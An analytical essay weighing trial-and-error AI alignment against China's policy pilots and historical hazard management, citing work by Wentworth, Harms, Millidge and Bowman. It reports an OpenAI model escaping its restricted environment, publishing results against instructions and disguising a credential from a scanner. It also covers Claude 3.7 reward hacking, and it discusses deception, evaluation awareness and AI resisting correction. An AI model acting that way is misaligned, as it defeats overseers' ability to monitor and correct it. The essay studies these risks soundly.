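# When trial-and-error AI alignment fails, and what China's policy experiments teach about it

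## Learning by trial in Chinese policy and in AI alignment

AI alignment means making an AI system act as its developers and users intend, including in untested situations. The companies that build the most capable systems, including OpenAI and Anthropic, do this largely by trial and error. They train a model, test it, let some people use it, watch what goes wrong, and correct the next version. Iterative alignment is a fitting name for this method.

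Trial and error has a longer and much larger record in government than in AI alignment. China's Communist leaders were trying out policies in selected villages before they took power in 1949, and since about 1980 they have run pilots more systematically than almost any other government. A pilot is a trial of a policy or AI model in a limited place or group before a decision on wider use. Roll-out is the extension of the policy or model to everyone who will live under it or use it. Some Chinese pilots led to reforms that transformed the economy, while others misled the officials who had ordered them. Researchers can now see the results of many of these pilots, whereas AI developers have far less hindsight. The Chinese record is therefore of some use in judging when to trust a method that depends on making mistakes.

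### How developers align a model

Language models such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are first trained to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing. At that stage, a model can continue almost any document, but it needs further training before it tends consistently to give helpful answers rather than harmful or false ones.

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People read two answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to score answers so that the gap between two scores predicts the raters' choice. In the standard formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−d), where d is the score of A minus the score of B. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. The language model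 then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Raters usually approve of good behaviour, but when the two differ, the training reinforces what raters approve of.

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), calls RLHF key to training the early assistants and says developers now usually have another AI grade the model's actions against a written "spec" or "constitution". This works well on average, but it depends on training having covered enough situations. In an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI's agents respected a limit on manipulating people but still took other actions outside their task. A different approach gives the model texts that encourage aligned behaviour and relies on it to generalise from them. This can fail later, when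 hard training toward difficult goals teaches the model to bend its good-sounding reasoning until it permits whatever achieves the goal.

Pachocki acknowledges that large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them. He sees no satisfactory theory of how models generalise, and thinks one is unlikely to arrive soon without help from more powerful AI. Developers therefore have to examine the models they have made, which they do in a loop of trying, observing, correcting and widening. A developer tries a model by training it and running pre-deployment evaluations, which test its behaviour or abilities before it goes into use. Observation continues in a staged release, in which a small group, often the company's own staff, uses the model under monitoring. Correction can mean retraining, new safeguards or a rollback to the earlier version. If the results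 satisfy the developer, it widens access and starts again with a more capable model. The step size is how much more powerful or more widely used the system becomes between one round of checks and the next.

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, an April 2025 essay by the researcher Sam Bowman, describes a version of this loop for a future system about as able as a human expert. Developers start from a pretrained model and fine-tune it, partly on human preferences, auditing it several times along the way with many methods at once. If an audit turns up a warning sign, they look for the cause, rewind the training as far as necessary and try again. Once the signs stop, they deploy the system but keep monitoring it, and if new signs appear they look for the cause again. If the same failures keep coming back, they change plans. In a modest real example that Bowman gives, tests on partly trained versions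 of Claude 3.7 found reward hacking, in which a model earns the score for a coding task without doing it properly, and adjustments to the training partly reduced it.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a fuller case. The company had trained a model to work alone for very long periods and gave some staff limited, monitored access to it. Earlier models tended to give up when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way round it. In one task it got out of its restricted environment and published results on a public website, although its instructions were to report them only inside the company. In another it disguised a credential so that an automated scanner would miss it. OpenAI's existing evaluations had caught neither behaviour. The company paused access and wrote new evaluations based on the incidents. It also trained the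 model to retain its instructions through long sessions, and added a monitor that follows the whole task, because a harmful sequence can be made up of steps that each look harmless.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. Several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention. This is how advocates of trial and error hope the process will work, though testing safeguards on known failures is weak evidence of how they would handle unknown ones. The failure was also much easier to find because the model had written, both in its comments to the user and in its reasoning, that it was getting round the scanner.

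### The developers' case for learning from release

In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* already favored a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do all cognitive tasks as well as a person or better, over a sudden one. It proposed to handle deployment with a tight loop of learning and iteration. Two years later, OpenAI explained its reasoning in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company wrote that it used to picture AGI as a single moment when AI would jump from solving toy problems to changing the world. If that were right, developers could learn little from today's systems about the dangerous one, and could only practice for it by treating weak systems with more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI gives this earlier view as its reason for initially withholding GPT‑2, a 2019 text generator, over fears of malicious use.

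OpenAI now regards the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If each system resembles the one before it, experience with the current model is the best guide to making the next one safe, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety." Release also gives society time to adapt. But for this argument to hold, usefulness must rise smoothly, and the ways models fail must change slowly enough for earlier corrections to remain relevant. OpenAI partly concedes this when it describes insights from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It also foresees models too risky for ordinary release, which it might test in secure settings or limit to trusted users.

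Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, immediately objected to the post and accused the company of rewriting its history. Fortune (2025) reported that he thought the post pushed OpenAI toward releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. His complaint about the burden of proof has some force, because a developer that waits for observed harm gives up part of the warning that cautious early trials were supposed to provide.

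In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz disputes that AI progress is continuous. He thinks several past models were plausibly jumps, and he expects that at some future jump existing safety methods will stop working just as failures become more dangerous, because greater capability causes both. He supports gradual release for now, provided developers use it partly to learn when to stop. He likewise defends the caution over GPT‑2, because nobody knew what the model would do in the world and the sensible way to find out was to test it while OpenAI could still switch it off. The alignment researcher John Wentworth goes further and argues that the cases most worth worrying about are those where trial and error fails.

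Anthropic's argument assumes that time is short. Bowman would prefer a thorough understanding of alignment but doubts that anyone will have it before the first human-level systems arrive. His plan therefore assumes that some known technique could probably reveal in time whether such a system is misaligned enough to cause irreversible failure, meaning a failure after which nobody can restore the earlier state or make further corrections. He also assumes that ordinary methods can align these systems, at least under ideal conditions, but will sometimes fail to. No single test is reliable enough, so he wants half a dozen or more that work largely independently.

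Bowman's essay acknowledges that each time developers following this plan catch a problem, retrain and test again, they apply a little selection pressure against their own tests. After many rounds, the surviving model may be well aligned, or it may be misaligned in ways the tests can't detect. Bowman thinks developers with an excellent and varied set of tests might run the loop thousands of times without much damage. But a handful of rounds could ruin the tests if there were only two or three of them and developers were unlucky. These are judgements rather than measurements, and he says they depend on how likely one thought misalignment was to begin with.

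Anthropic applies the same thinking to its own rules. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, is based on the belief that risk governance should be "proportional, iterative, and exportable". When Anthropic (2026) issued the third version in February, it cited more than two years of experience with the policy's benefits and shortcomings. By August, the company also had AI agents doing alignment research by trial and error. Its automated researcher worked on ten alignment failures, one at a time. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to perfect performance, against 20% for human researchers. However, the humans had at most eight hours and could not revise their proposals after seeing results, so some of the difference may come from the agents' repeated trials.

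Despite this, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, and he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace. He expects that, on the current path, the next few years will bring jumps in capability at least as large as those of the previous three. He still wants to improve alignment step by step, but his forecast is hard to reconcile with the optimistic version of the 2025 argument, in which capabilities arrive in increments small enough to learn from.

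### From point to surface

The basic unit of Chinese policy piloting is the *shidian*, or experimental point, a place or organisation that tries a particular policy. An experimental zone is a whole local jurisdiction to which the central government gives broad discretion. The best-known is Shenzhen, which became a special economic zone in 1980. A model site is a place whose methods leaders hold up for others to copy. Beijing also issues provisional regulations "for trial implementation". Officials can use all of these to move from "point to surface" (*youdian daomian*), their term for trying a policy at selected sites and then spreading it to the country. This reverses the usual order of lawmaking, since implementation comes before the general law.

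In *From Local Experiments to National Policy* (2008), the political scientist Sebastian Heilmann traces this habit to the base areas, the rural territories that the Communists controlled during their long war for power. In 1928 Deng Zihui, a party organiser in Minxi, in the west of Fujian province, was trying out land reform locally before extending it. In 1943 Mao Zedong made the method a guideline for the whole party, telling leaders to break through at a single point, gain experience there and use it to direct work elsewhere. When China's leaders began to reform the economy in 1978, they and their officials had been working this way for decades. In *Maximum Tinkering under Uncertainty* (2009), Heilmann argues that the top-heavy systems of Soviet-type states never managed to generate policy options locally, and he credits China's revolutionary inheritance for the difference.

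The centre set the goals of the reforms after 1978 and local officials searched for the means, so Beijing did more than tolerate spontaneous local invention. Heilmann (2008), in *Policy Experimentation in China's Economic Rise*, calls this pattern "experimentation under hierarchy". *Experimentation under Hierarchy*, his working paper of the same year, defines it as a process that legitimises local initiative while the hierarchy keeps ultimate control. Senior leaders signalled their priorities in speeches, documents and development plans, and a local official could justify even an unapproved experiment as a search for ways to meet them. Those leaders could protect an experiment or stop it, and they decided which results would spread. Heilmann repeats a peasant's remark, from a study of rural health care, that without a push from the top the base falls apart.

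The goals of China's policy experiments were often vague and changed over time. Reform of the state-owned enterprises shows how long such experimentation can take. Policymakers couldn't agree on what the state sector should finally look like, and strong interests opposed change. According to Heilmann, repeated experiments from 1978 to the mid-1990s adjusted these firms' incentives and legal forms without changing their protected status. The Tokyo Foundation reports that work on a national bankruptcy rule began in 1983, and the Enterprise Bankruptcy Law took effect in 2007. Judged on efficiency alone, much of this was wasteful. Heilmann argues in its defence that the trials taught officials and managers about the drawbacks of reform and which measures might work, and weakened old convictions. The trials laid the groundwork for the decisive reforms, but it was outside pressure from the Asian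 financial crisis and negotiations to join the World Trade Organization that brought them about.

Heilmann found that the experiments also worked much better in some fields than in others. They did well in sectors where political elites could gain from new private and international business. They largely failed to produce effective social goods, which would have required active supervision by society and strict enforcement from the centre. This may be his most useful result for readers outside China. The same officials used the same method in both fields, but people with power stood to benefit from its success only in the first.

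*Bottom Up Institutional Change and Growth in China* (2025) finds that counties adopting bottom-up reforms early were typically politically peripheral, which suggests that weak oversight allowed them to try risky ideas. The central government may therefore have chosen which reforms to spread but had little influence on where the boldest ones began. *Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2026) maps millions of Chinese policy documents from 2004 to 2020 and finds that a turn toward central control after 2013 reduced local adaptation, often at an economic cost.

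### What officials and models have in common

Neither Beijing nor an AI developer can see everything it oversees. Ministers can't watch every county, and much of what they know about a pilot comes from the people running it. A developer can record what its model does in a test but can't foresee every request and setting the model will meet afterwards. OpenAI says that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour. The division of labour is also similar. Developers write down the goals in a spec or a constitution, and the training process searches for behaviour that scores well against them. As in a county, the search can find solutions that those who set the goals would never have thought of or would never have approved.

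In both settings, the party being tested also benefits from looking successful. Liu and Huang (2025), summarising Heilmann's model in *Institutionalized trial and error*, write that local officials run experiments because they face pressing problems or want promotion. A successful pilot serves both purposes. Training likewise rewards a model for what its graders see, so a model that understood how its developers grade it could show them what they want to see. Anthropic, introducing its research on hidden objectives, compares this situation to King Lear judging his daughters by their speeches. The risk grows with evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, because the model may then behave differently.

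Nobody can test a policy on the whole country without adopting it, or test a model on all its future uses, so trials rely on a sample of a few sites or a few thousand inputs. The results apply more widely only if the test is representative, meaning that the sites or inputs, and the conditions of the trial, resemble those of general use. China's pilots were often unrepresentative. *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2025) found that most pilots took place at favourable sites and that local politicians made efforts that the national roll-out could not repeat.

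Heilmann's finding about social goods suggests another parallel, though a conjectural one. Developers have strong commercial reasons to correct faults that customers notice. They have less reason to correct faults that harm outsiders or do harm only years later, so trial and error may do as little about those faults as it did for China's social services.

### Where the comparison is weak

Anyone who knows how the Chinese state promotes its cadres can guess fairly well how an ambitious county leader will distort a policy pilot. A model has no such career incentive, and any tendency to please its graders comes from training. That tendency may take a form nobody expected, and may involve no intention at all. Bowman thought in 2025 that the misalignment researchers had found so far generally came from understandable mistakes in training, and that there was little sign of models subtly working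 against their developers. Researchers can therefore use evidence about how officials game tests to decide what to look for in a model, but not to estimate how often it will occur.

Developers can also put identical copies of a model through thousands of situations, change one thing and run them again, or go back to last month's version. A ministry can't return a county to its earlier state and try a different policy. But differences between provinces offer some protection against a bad national policy, because a sensible local official may quietly soften it. Identical copies of a model lack that protection, so after a roll-out the same flaw is present wherever the model is in use.

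Developers can also inspect a model's thinking to some extent, by examining its internal workings and reading the reasoning it writes out before it acts, which no inspector can do with a county secretary. Bowman reports that in a first major trial of such audits, under fairly favourable conditions, several independent methods revealed facts about a model's alignment that ordinary behavioural tests did not readily show. It is unclear how long this advantage will last. OpenAI has relied mainly on reading models' written reasoning to monitor them, but Pachocki says the company can rely on it less and less, partly because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and partly because they can do more without writing any.

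The biggest difference between the two cases is that an AI system could become more capable than the people overseeing it. A province may outwit Beijing for a while, but it cannot become more capable than the central government. Heilmann writes that the shadow of hierarchy never quite disappears, even for the boldest local policymakers. Leaders could end any Chinese pilot. A developer's authority over a model depends on people being able to judge the model's work and stop it, which is why Bowman limits his plan to systems of roughly human ability. Existing methods may fail to align a system that reasons much better than people do, and such a system might get past tests in ways no human tester had imagined. No county in a Chinese pilot became more capable than the state, so the Chinese record offers no direct evidence about how well trial and error would work on such a system.

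## Deciding whether a problem can be solved by trial and error

Before planning a trial, people need to decide whether the problem can be solved by trial and error at all. Political scientists debated this question in the 1970s and 1980s, when people worried about pesticides and nuclear reactors. They described fairly clearly the conditions that must hold for people to try something, observe the result and correct their mistakes. Alignment researchers disagree sharply about whether advanced AI will meet those conditions.

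### What the loop needs

In March 1979 a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania overheated and released radioactive gas. Days later, in *Trial Without Error* (1979), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky attacked the idea that nobody should try a new technology without a guarantee against error. He wrote that people who are not allowed to act until they know the outcome cannot do anything new, and that they also learn less, because fewer trials produce fewer mistakes to learn from.

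In *Anticipation Versus Resilience*, Wildavsky distinguishes anticipation, in which a central authority predicts and prevents dangers, from resilience, the capacity to cope with unexpected dangers once they have appeared. He thinks resilience is the worse choice only when people know the what, when, how and how much, and act accordingly. Few new technologies come close to meeting those conditions. But a danger that is hard to predict may also be hard to recover from. Wildavsky warned in 1979 that relying entirely on resilience would overload people's ability to respond, and in *Searching for Safety* he accepts that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm.

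In *Averting Catastrophe* (1988), Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse studied how the United States had handled five hazards, including toxic chemicals and nuclear power. They had assumed that slow feedback and severe consequences would make trial and error unsuitable for chemicals, but the history of pesticides surprised them. Soon after farmers began using inorganic pesticides in the 1870s, beekeepers noticed damage to their bees. Others doubted the beekeepers at first, but orchard owners took an interest because they needed the bees for pollination. Entomologists put netting over a tree with bees inside, sprayed it in the usual way and found that a high percentage of the bees died. By the 1890s agricultural advisers were telling farmers to wait until the trees had finished blossoming before spraying, and orchard owners quickly did so.

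That episode met all five conditions for the loop. The failure occurred during the trial, when farmers could still change their methods, and someone noticed it. The netting test identified the cause. The new timing removed that cause, not just a symptom, because it kept the spray off the blossom that drew the bees. There was also time for another round the following spring. Morone and Woodhouse themselves name two necessary conditions: the effects of errors must be bearably mild, and intelligible feedback must arrive fairly promptly. They treat both as matters of degree.

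Some failures are too large or too varied to reproduce in a trial. Engineers could deliberately melt down a reactor somewhere remote, but a meltdown can follow many courses, and Morone and Woodhouse doubt that even several such tests would settle much. Other failures go unnoticed. Damage to the ozone layer was so diffuse and subtle that no victim raised the alarm, and scientists had to predict it from theory and computer models.

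Causes can be just as hard to identify. If a police department puts more officers in the subway and crime falls, the cause may be the officers, the economy or the weather. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, societies have tended to manage risks better where they understand how the harm occurs, even when the technology is new. A wrong diagnosis can still be useful. In 1925, newspapers wrongly blamed an epidemic in southern New Jersey and Philadelphia on spray residues on fruit, but federal inspectors did find apples with very high residues.

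The correction to arsenic sprays removed only a symptom. In the 1880s American farmers favoured London Purple, an arsenic insecticide that burned the plants. Chemists developed lead arsenate in 1892, which showed that burning was avoidable, and manufacturers gradually moved towards gentler preparations. But farmers were still spraying arsenic, and by the 1920s the soil in some orchards held as much as 600 parts per million, more than forty times the natural level. Growers struggled to keep newly planted trees alive.

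When time is short, people can sometimes run several trials at once. The scientists who built the first atomic bomb pursued several methods of enriching uranium in parallel, adjusting as results came in, because they did not have time to try them one after another. This only helps if no single trial can do enough damage to stop the others.

### Wentworth's argument

John Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, agrees with supporters of trial and error that people are good at it and that it works well in most technical fields. If developers can see alignment problems and keep correcting them, he reasons, humanity will probably survive advanced AI. The futures in which AI kills everyone are therefore mostly ones in which this process has failed, and he argues that people who want to reduce that risk should concentrate on those futures. He later added that ordinary business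 already supplies plenty of iteration, because customers complain, engineers log bugs and companies hire testers whether or not alignment researchers get involved.

Wentworth gives five reasons why the loop might break. One is a sudden jump in capability, which would leave no time for another round, so the system that made the jump would have to be right the first time. A reader objected that the real obstacle is irreversible catastrophe rather than speed, since even gradual progress allows a limited number of rounds, and Wentworth agreed. This objection leads to the problem of the critical try, the first use of an AI system that could permanently take away people's ability to correct it.

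Deception would keep failures from showing up in trials. A system with its own aims might behave well to mislead its developers, who would then learn little by watching it. Wentworth lists jumps and deception because they are the reasons people usually discuss, but he thinks trial and error is more likely to fail in less dramatic ways.

One of these is that problems become hidden. Wentworth imagines a software executive worried about the many errors in her company's product. She pays developers a bonus for changes that reduce the error messages on her dashboard and docks their pay for changes that increase them. The developers respond by making the program fail silently. They may fix some real bugs too, but the customers' experience gets worse over time because faults build up without anyone at the company seeing them. Nobody has to intend to deceive her, since silent failure earns the bonus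 whatever the developers intend.

People may also not know what to look for. Suppose someone asks a future AI for a cheap fusion generator, builds it, confirms that it works and publishes the plans, without asking whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb. Testing it as a generator would not reveal that danger. An AI could suggest questions to ask, but people would need enough knowledge to tell good advice from bad. Wentworth describes a medieval lord with two AI advisers. One warns him that a strange powder will explode, and the other assures him that the process for making it lets people see distant places. The lord can't tell who is right by listening to them argue, and to test the powder he would have to mix explosives on the instructions of an adviser he has no reason to trust.

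Wentworth's historical example is leaded petrol. It made engines run more smoothly, but laboratory tests would not have revealed that it made people less intelligent and more aggressive, because those effects appeared only after decades of use on a huge scale. Another reader replied that the inventors knew lead was harmful and sold the petrol for profit. If so, better tests would have helped less than Wentworth suggests, because part of the failure was that people sold the petrol despite what they knew about lead.

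The reason Wentworth considers most fundamental, which comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is that trial and error gets people only what they can measure. It can find the best way to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because Bob's vote is easy to observe. It is much less useful for helping Bob decide whether he should vote for her, because no quick measurement shows whether he has judged well. Wentworth argues that working out what people want is itself a central problem in alignment, whereas in most fields people know roughly what they want and look for a way to get it.

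Wentworth's examples are persuasive partly because they are ordinary, but that also weakens his argument, since organisations hide problems all the time and humanity has survived. He answers that people with only twentieth-century abilities would have found it hard to wipe out their own species. Another explanation, from a reader, is that a company that hides too much loses its customers and fails before it can threaten anyone outside. That protection requires many competitors of limited power, and a sufficiently capable AI system might have no real competitors.

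A further objection is that Wentworth treats the loop as either working or failing, when it could work to varying degrees. If survival requires it to work above some threshold, extra research might get developers past that threshold. Wentworth replied that we are unlikely to land close to the threshold on either side. He puts the probability that iteration alone fails to align AGI close to 1. His examples show that the loop can break in several ways, but they don't support a probability that high.

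### Does RLHF hide problems?

Wentworth calls RLHF "uniquely terrible" among alignment methods because it rewards a model for what looks good to raters, much as the executive rewarded her developers for a quiet dashboard. Suppose a language model fails at a task and can either admit this or give a wrong answer that looks right. A rater who can't spot the mistake will usually prefer the wrong answer, and training then makes such errors more common. This can happen even with a weak model if it makes a kind of mistake that people regularly overlook.

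How much damage this does depends on whether training removes faults or only disguises them. A model might have 100 faults, of which raters can see 80. If training removes 60 of the visible faults and leaves the rest alone, 40 remain and half of them are hidden. The model has improved, although its remaining faults are harder to find. If training instead removes 30 visible faults and disguises another 30, 70 remain and 50 of them are hidden, up from 20. Wentworth accepts that RLHF will probably fix some problems in the short term. To show that it breaks the loop, he would need evidence that it disguises faults on a large scale, but his essay offers only an analogy.

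Developers have reported incidents such as the reward hacking in Claude 3.7 and the credential that OpenAI's model disguised, so training evidently hadn't made these faults invisible. But developers can only report faults that someone has found, so these reports don't show how many remain hidden, and they don't settle whether alignment can be solved by trial and error.

The word "uniquely" is hard to defend. Wentworth himself extends the worry to any organisation that trains away the problems it can see without addressing their causes. Using an AI as the grader may change which faults go unnoticed, but training still favours whatever the grader overlooks. Bowman's repeated audits have some of the same problem. The executive could protect herself by asking customers about their experience, since nobody's bonus depends on their answers. Developers similarly need to keep some evidence about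 a model out of its training.

### Two replies to Wentworth

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, shares much of Wentworth's pessimism. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, Harms (2025) calls it reckless to try to build a superintelligence by such methods and expects the attempt to fail. But he disputes that anyone can know this in advance. He imagines starting with an AI that is roughly corrigible, meaning it lets people correct it and shut it down, at least in situations like those in its training. It has the abilities of perhaps a thousand very clever people working fast. Its overseers decide how many copies run, read its thoughts and set traps for it. Harms asks whether they could carefully improve it until it was fully corrigible.

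Harms reduces Wentworth's five reasons to three. He treats deception and hidden problems as variants of one obstacle, and he combines not knowing what to look for with getting only what one measures. His high-end intuitive estimates of the chance of disaster are 25% from capability jumps, 50% from deception and 70% from confusion about the goal. The chances of getting past each obstacle are then 75%, 50% and 30%. Harms multiplies these, which gives a chance of 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.1125, or about 11%, of getting past all three if the obstacles are independent.

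The result depends heavily on how the reasons are grouped. If all five were separate obstacles, and each variant carried the same risk as its group, the chance of success would fall below 2%. The result also assumes that the obstacles are independent. If any team careful enough to overcome confusion about the goal would also overcome the other two, the chance would be 30%. Harms calls the estimate thinking out loud, and the exact number matters less than his broader position that all of Wentworth's reasons can be serious without making failure certain.

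Harms hopes, among other things, that a roughly corrigible AI would search its own mind for schemes and report them. Wentworth answered that training can only reward output that looks as if it came from such a search. Faking the search may be easier than doing it, much as today's models sometimes settle on an answer and then invent an explanation. Harms replied that a teacher can't directly observe whether a student understands algebra, but she can set harder problems, leave the room and ask for essays on the principles. If the student keeps passing, it eventually becomes reasonable to say that the student knows algebra.

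Wentworth was not persuaded. He argued that when people measure something easy as a stand-in for something hard, they usually misunderstand how the two are related, so badly that they would do better to ignore the measurement. This seems too strong, because developers have found and corrected real faults in their models by watching behaviour. But Harms's comparison is also too optimistic. A teacher can check the answers to algebra problems, but nobody can check a model's motives that way, and a model with evaluation awareness may recognise a test designed to make it think it is unobserved.

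In a 2022 reply to Wentworth, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that whether iteration is possible depends partly on people's choices. Iteration is more likely to work if developers learn to contain AI systems, look inside them and study weaker models thoroughly. Millidge thinks the chance of aligning an AGI at the first attempt is extremely low, because scientists have hardly ever solved a major problem without experimenting on the thing they were studying. He concludes that even if iteration is probably unsafe, most of humanity's chance of survival lies in making it safer.

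Millidge also suggests a way to handle the selection pressure that worries Bowman. Suppose a badly aligned model has a 5% chance of passing an audit by luck. If developers retrain and audit it 20 times without improving it, the chance that at least one version passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The standard statistical correction is to make each test stricter in proportion to the number of attempts. With 20 attempts, each audit could let through only 0.25% of badly aligned models. This corrects for luck, but not for training that steers a model towards flaws the audit can't detect. To address that, Millidge suggests keeping some tests out of the training process and abandoning the whole process if the model fails any of them.

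He concedes that people might be unable to change whether iteration is possible, but he thinks it very likely that they could do something to improve the odds. There is some historical evidence for this view. Morone and Woodhouse conclude that when a problem doesn't suit trial and error, decision makers should change the conditions until it does. In the mid-1970s scientists feared that recombinant DNA research, which splices genes from one organism into another, might create new epidemic diseases. The US National Institutes of Health prohibited six classes of experiment and required containment for the rest. As researchers tested worst cases and gained experience, regulators gradually dropped all the prohibitions and most of the containment rules.

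Nuclear regulators also began with strict precautions, but theirs grew tighter. Morone and Woodhouse attribute the difference to the risks of gene splicing being easier to contain and test. So Millidge is right that developers can improve the conditions for learning, but the nature of the problem limits how much. Nobody yet knows whether highly capable AI will be as easy to contain as those laboratory bacteria.

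### Complex problems and unclear goals

Despite China's experience with policy trials, its pilots have struggled with some kinds of problem. In the interview *China's Policy Failures*, the political scientist John Yasuda explains that growth targets suited pilots well because growth brought local governments more money, which gave them their own reason to meet the targets. Regulation is harder because it costs local governments money and often requires a national standard. Yasuda's research on aviation, finance and food safety links the difficulties to complexity, where a change in one part of a system affects many others, and to ambiguity, where officials have competing goals and no settled way to choose between them.

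China's aviation regulator succeeded with one problem, safety, and then failed with another. Chinese airlines had a poor safety record in the 1990s. The Civil Aviation Administration took firm control and ran trials of safety checklists, foreign-assisted pilot training and other measures. Yang Yuanyuan, who headed the agency from 2002 to 2007, made many of the decisions about these trials himself. He also slowed the industry's growth by closing routes and delaying aircraft deliveries so that he could find out where safety problems were arising. Accident rates fell well below the world average. Trial and error suited this problem because crashes are hard to miss, everyone wanted fewer of them, and the agency had the power to act on many of the causes.

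The agency then turned to delays, which averaged 43 minutes in China against 27 worldwide. In 2013 it launched a trial called "unrestricted take-off" at eight airports, which let flights leave without confirming that a runway slot would be open at their destination. As the trial spread, more flights left on time, but some then circled for hours before they could land. In 2016 the agency introduced trial rules requiring airlines to compensate passengers for delays, yet the average delay rose by 50% in 2017. It later stopped unpunctual airports from adding flights, which improved punctuality but reduced capacity. Delays were still frequent in China in 2019.

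People in the industry knew about the problem and one of its main causes. The military controls at least 70% of China's airspace and often holds unannounced drills along flight routes. In 2010 the chairman of China Eastern Airlines called for a reassessment of how civil and military users share the airspace, but it did not happen. The trials addressed the symptoms and not this cause. Unrestricted take-off was somewhat like the executive's dashboard, since departure figures improved while passengers waited in the air instead of on the ground.

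Fear of punishment made it harder to learn from the trials. Yasuda says that when Chinese officials discover a problem, they are asked why they weren't doing their jobs, so they tend to hold back bad news until it is too late to be useful. Pilots kept quiet about problems for fear of dismissal. Regulators sometimes opened restricted airspace temporarily to ease congestion, but air traffic controllers hesitated to send aircraft through it because they would be blamed if something went wrong. There was also no settled view of how to balance safety against punctuality and capacity.

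Financial regulators had more trouble identifying causes. In 2009 they opened a stock market board for young technology companies, with looser entry requirements but continued state control over listings. When it disappointed them, they couldn't tell whether the state had been too strict or the entry rules too lax. They tried a similar mixture in 2012 and failed again.

Yasuda developed his explanation from the same three sectors he uses to illustrate it, so it is plausible but still needs testing elsewhere. It is still relevant to AI developers, whose task looks more like reducing delays than preventing crashes. They want models that persist with hard tasks, stay within their instructions and avoid harm. Pushing harder on one of these aims can undermine another, as OpenAI found with its more persistent model.

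### Questions to ask about a proposed trial

- Could the failure that matters most happen during the trial, or only after roll-out?
- Who would notice it, and what would they lose by reporting it?
- If the result is bad, will anyone be able to tell which change was responsible?
- Can the people running the trial act on the cause, or does it lie outside their authority?
- If the fault were hidden instead of fixed, which evidence would look different?
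- When the goals conflict, which one gives way, and who decides?
- If this attempt fails, will there be time and opportunity for another?

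## Deciding whether a failed trial can be survived

Even a trial that suits the method well can fail so badly that nobody gets another attempt. Anyone planning one should therefore ask what the worst plausible failure would be and whether people could recover from it. They should also ask what would make the failure irreversible, because a precaution that works against one cause may be useless against another.

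### How failures become permanent

In 1954 the United States tested a thermonuclear bomb, Castle Bravo, on Bikini Atoll. As Nielsen (2026) recounts in *Which Future?*, the designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15. The fallout caused many deaths, though the exact number is disputed, and exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. The designers had wrongly assumed that the lithium-7 in the fuel would stay inert. They could correct that mistake in later bombs, so trial and error could continue, but nobody could undo the harm.

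A release can also be irreversible before it has done any harm. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it by moving users back to an earlier version. If the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers set in training that make it work, anyone can download and keep a copy. Users can also retrain their copies to remove the safeguards. If someone discovers a dangerous ability a year later, the company can warn people and publish a safer version, but it can't recall the copies already downloaded.

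Alignment researchers worry most about failures that destroy the means of correction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of NASA's Viking 1 lander in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026). The lander had worked on Mars for six years when its battery began to degrade. Its engineers had planned for such problems by making its software updatable by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect the battery, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive a correction, and the engineers never regained contact.

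Viking 1 cut itself off by accident, but a capable AI system might do so deliberately, because people who could change its goals or switch it off might stop it from achieving them. (Lock-in is a different problem, in which reversal remains technically possible but people who benefit from a change prevent it.) Developers can limit direct harm by keeping a trial small, and they can preserve their ability to recall a release by not publishing the weights. To protect the means of correction, they need to keep it out of reach of anything the trial might change, including the model.

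### What the ability to reverse is worth

Economists worked out the value of reversibility while studying whether to develop wild land. People who leave a valley alone can still build a dam there later, but if they build it and then realise how much they valued the valley, they can't get it back. Waiting therefore has a value beyond its immediate benefits, which economists call quasi-option value, because it lets people act on what they learn in the meantime. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, concluded that efficient policy in such cases will generally restrict the damaging activity to some extent.

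This can matter a lot, even to a government that cares only about averages. Suppose a reform would run for two periods. With probability 0.4 it is good and gains 10 in each period, and with probability 0.6 it is bad and loses 10 in each. Doing nothing is worth 0. If the government can't reverse the reform, the reform's expected value is 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × (−20) = −4, so the government should not adopt it.

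Now suppose the government learns after one period whether the reform is good, and can reverse a bad one at a further loss of c. A bad reform then loses 10 + c in total, and the expected value is 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × (−10 − c) = 2 − 0.6c. If c is 0, the reform is worth 2, and it is worth trying as long as c is below about 3.3. The reform is still more likely to be bad than good, but the government only has to keep it if it works.

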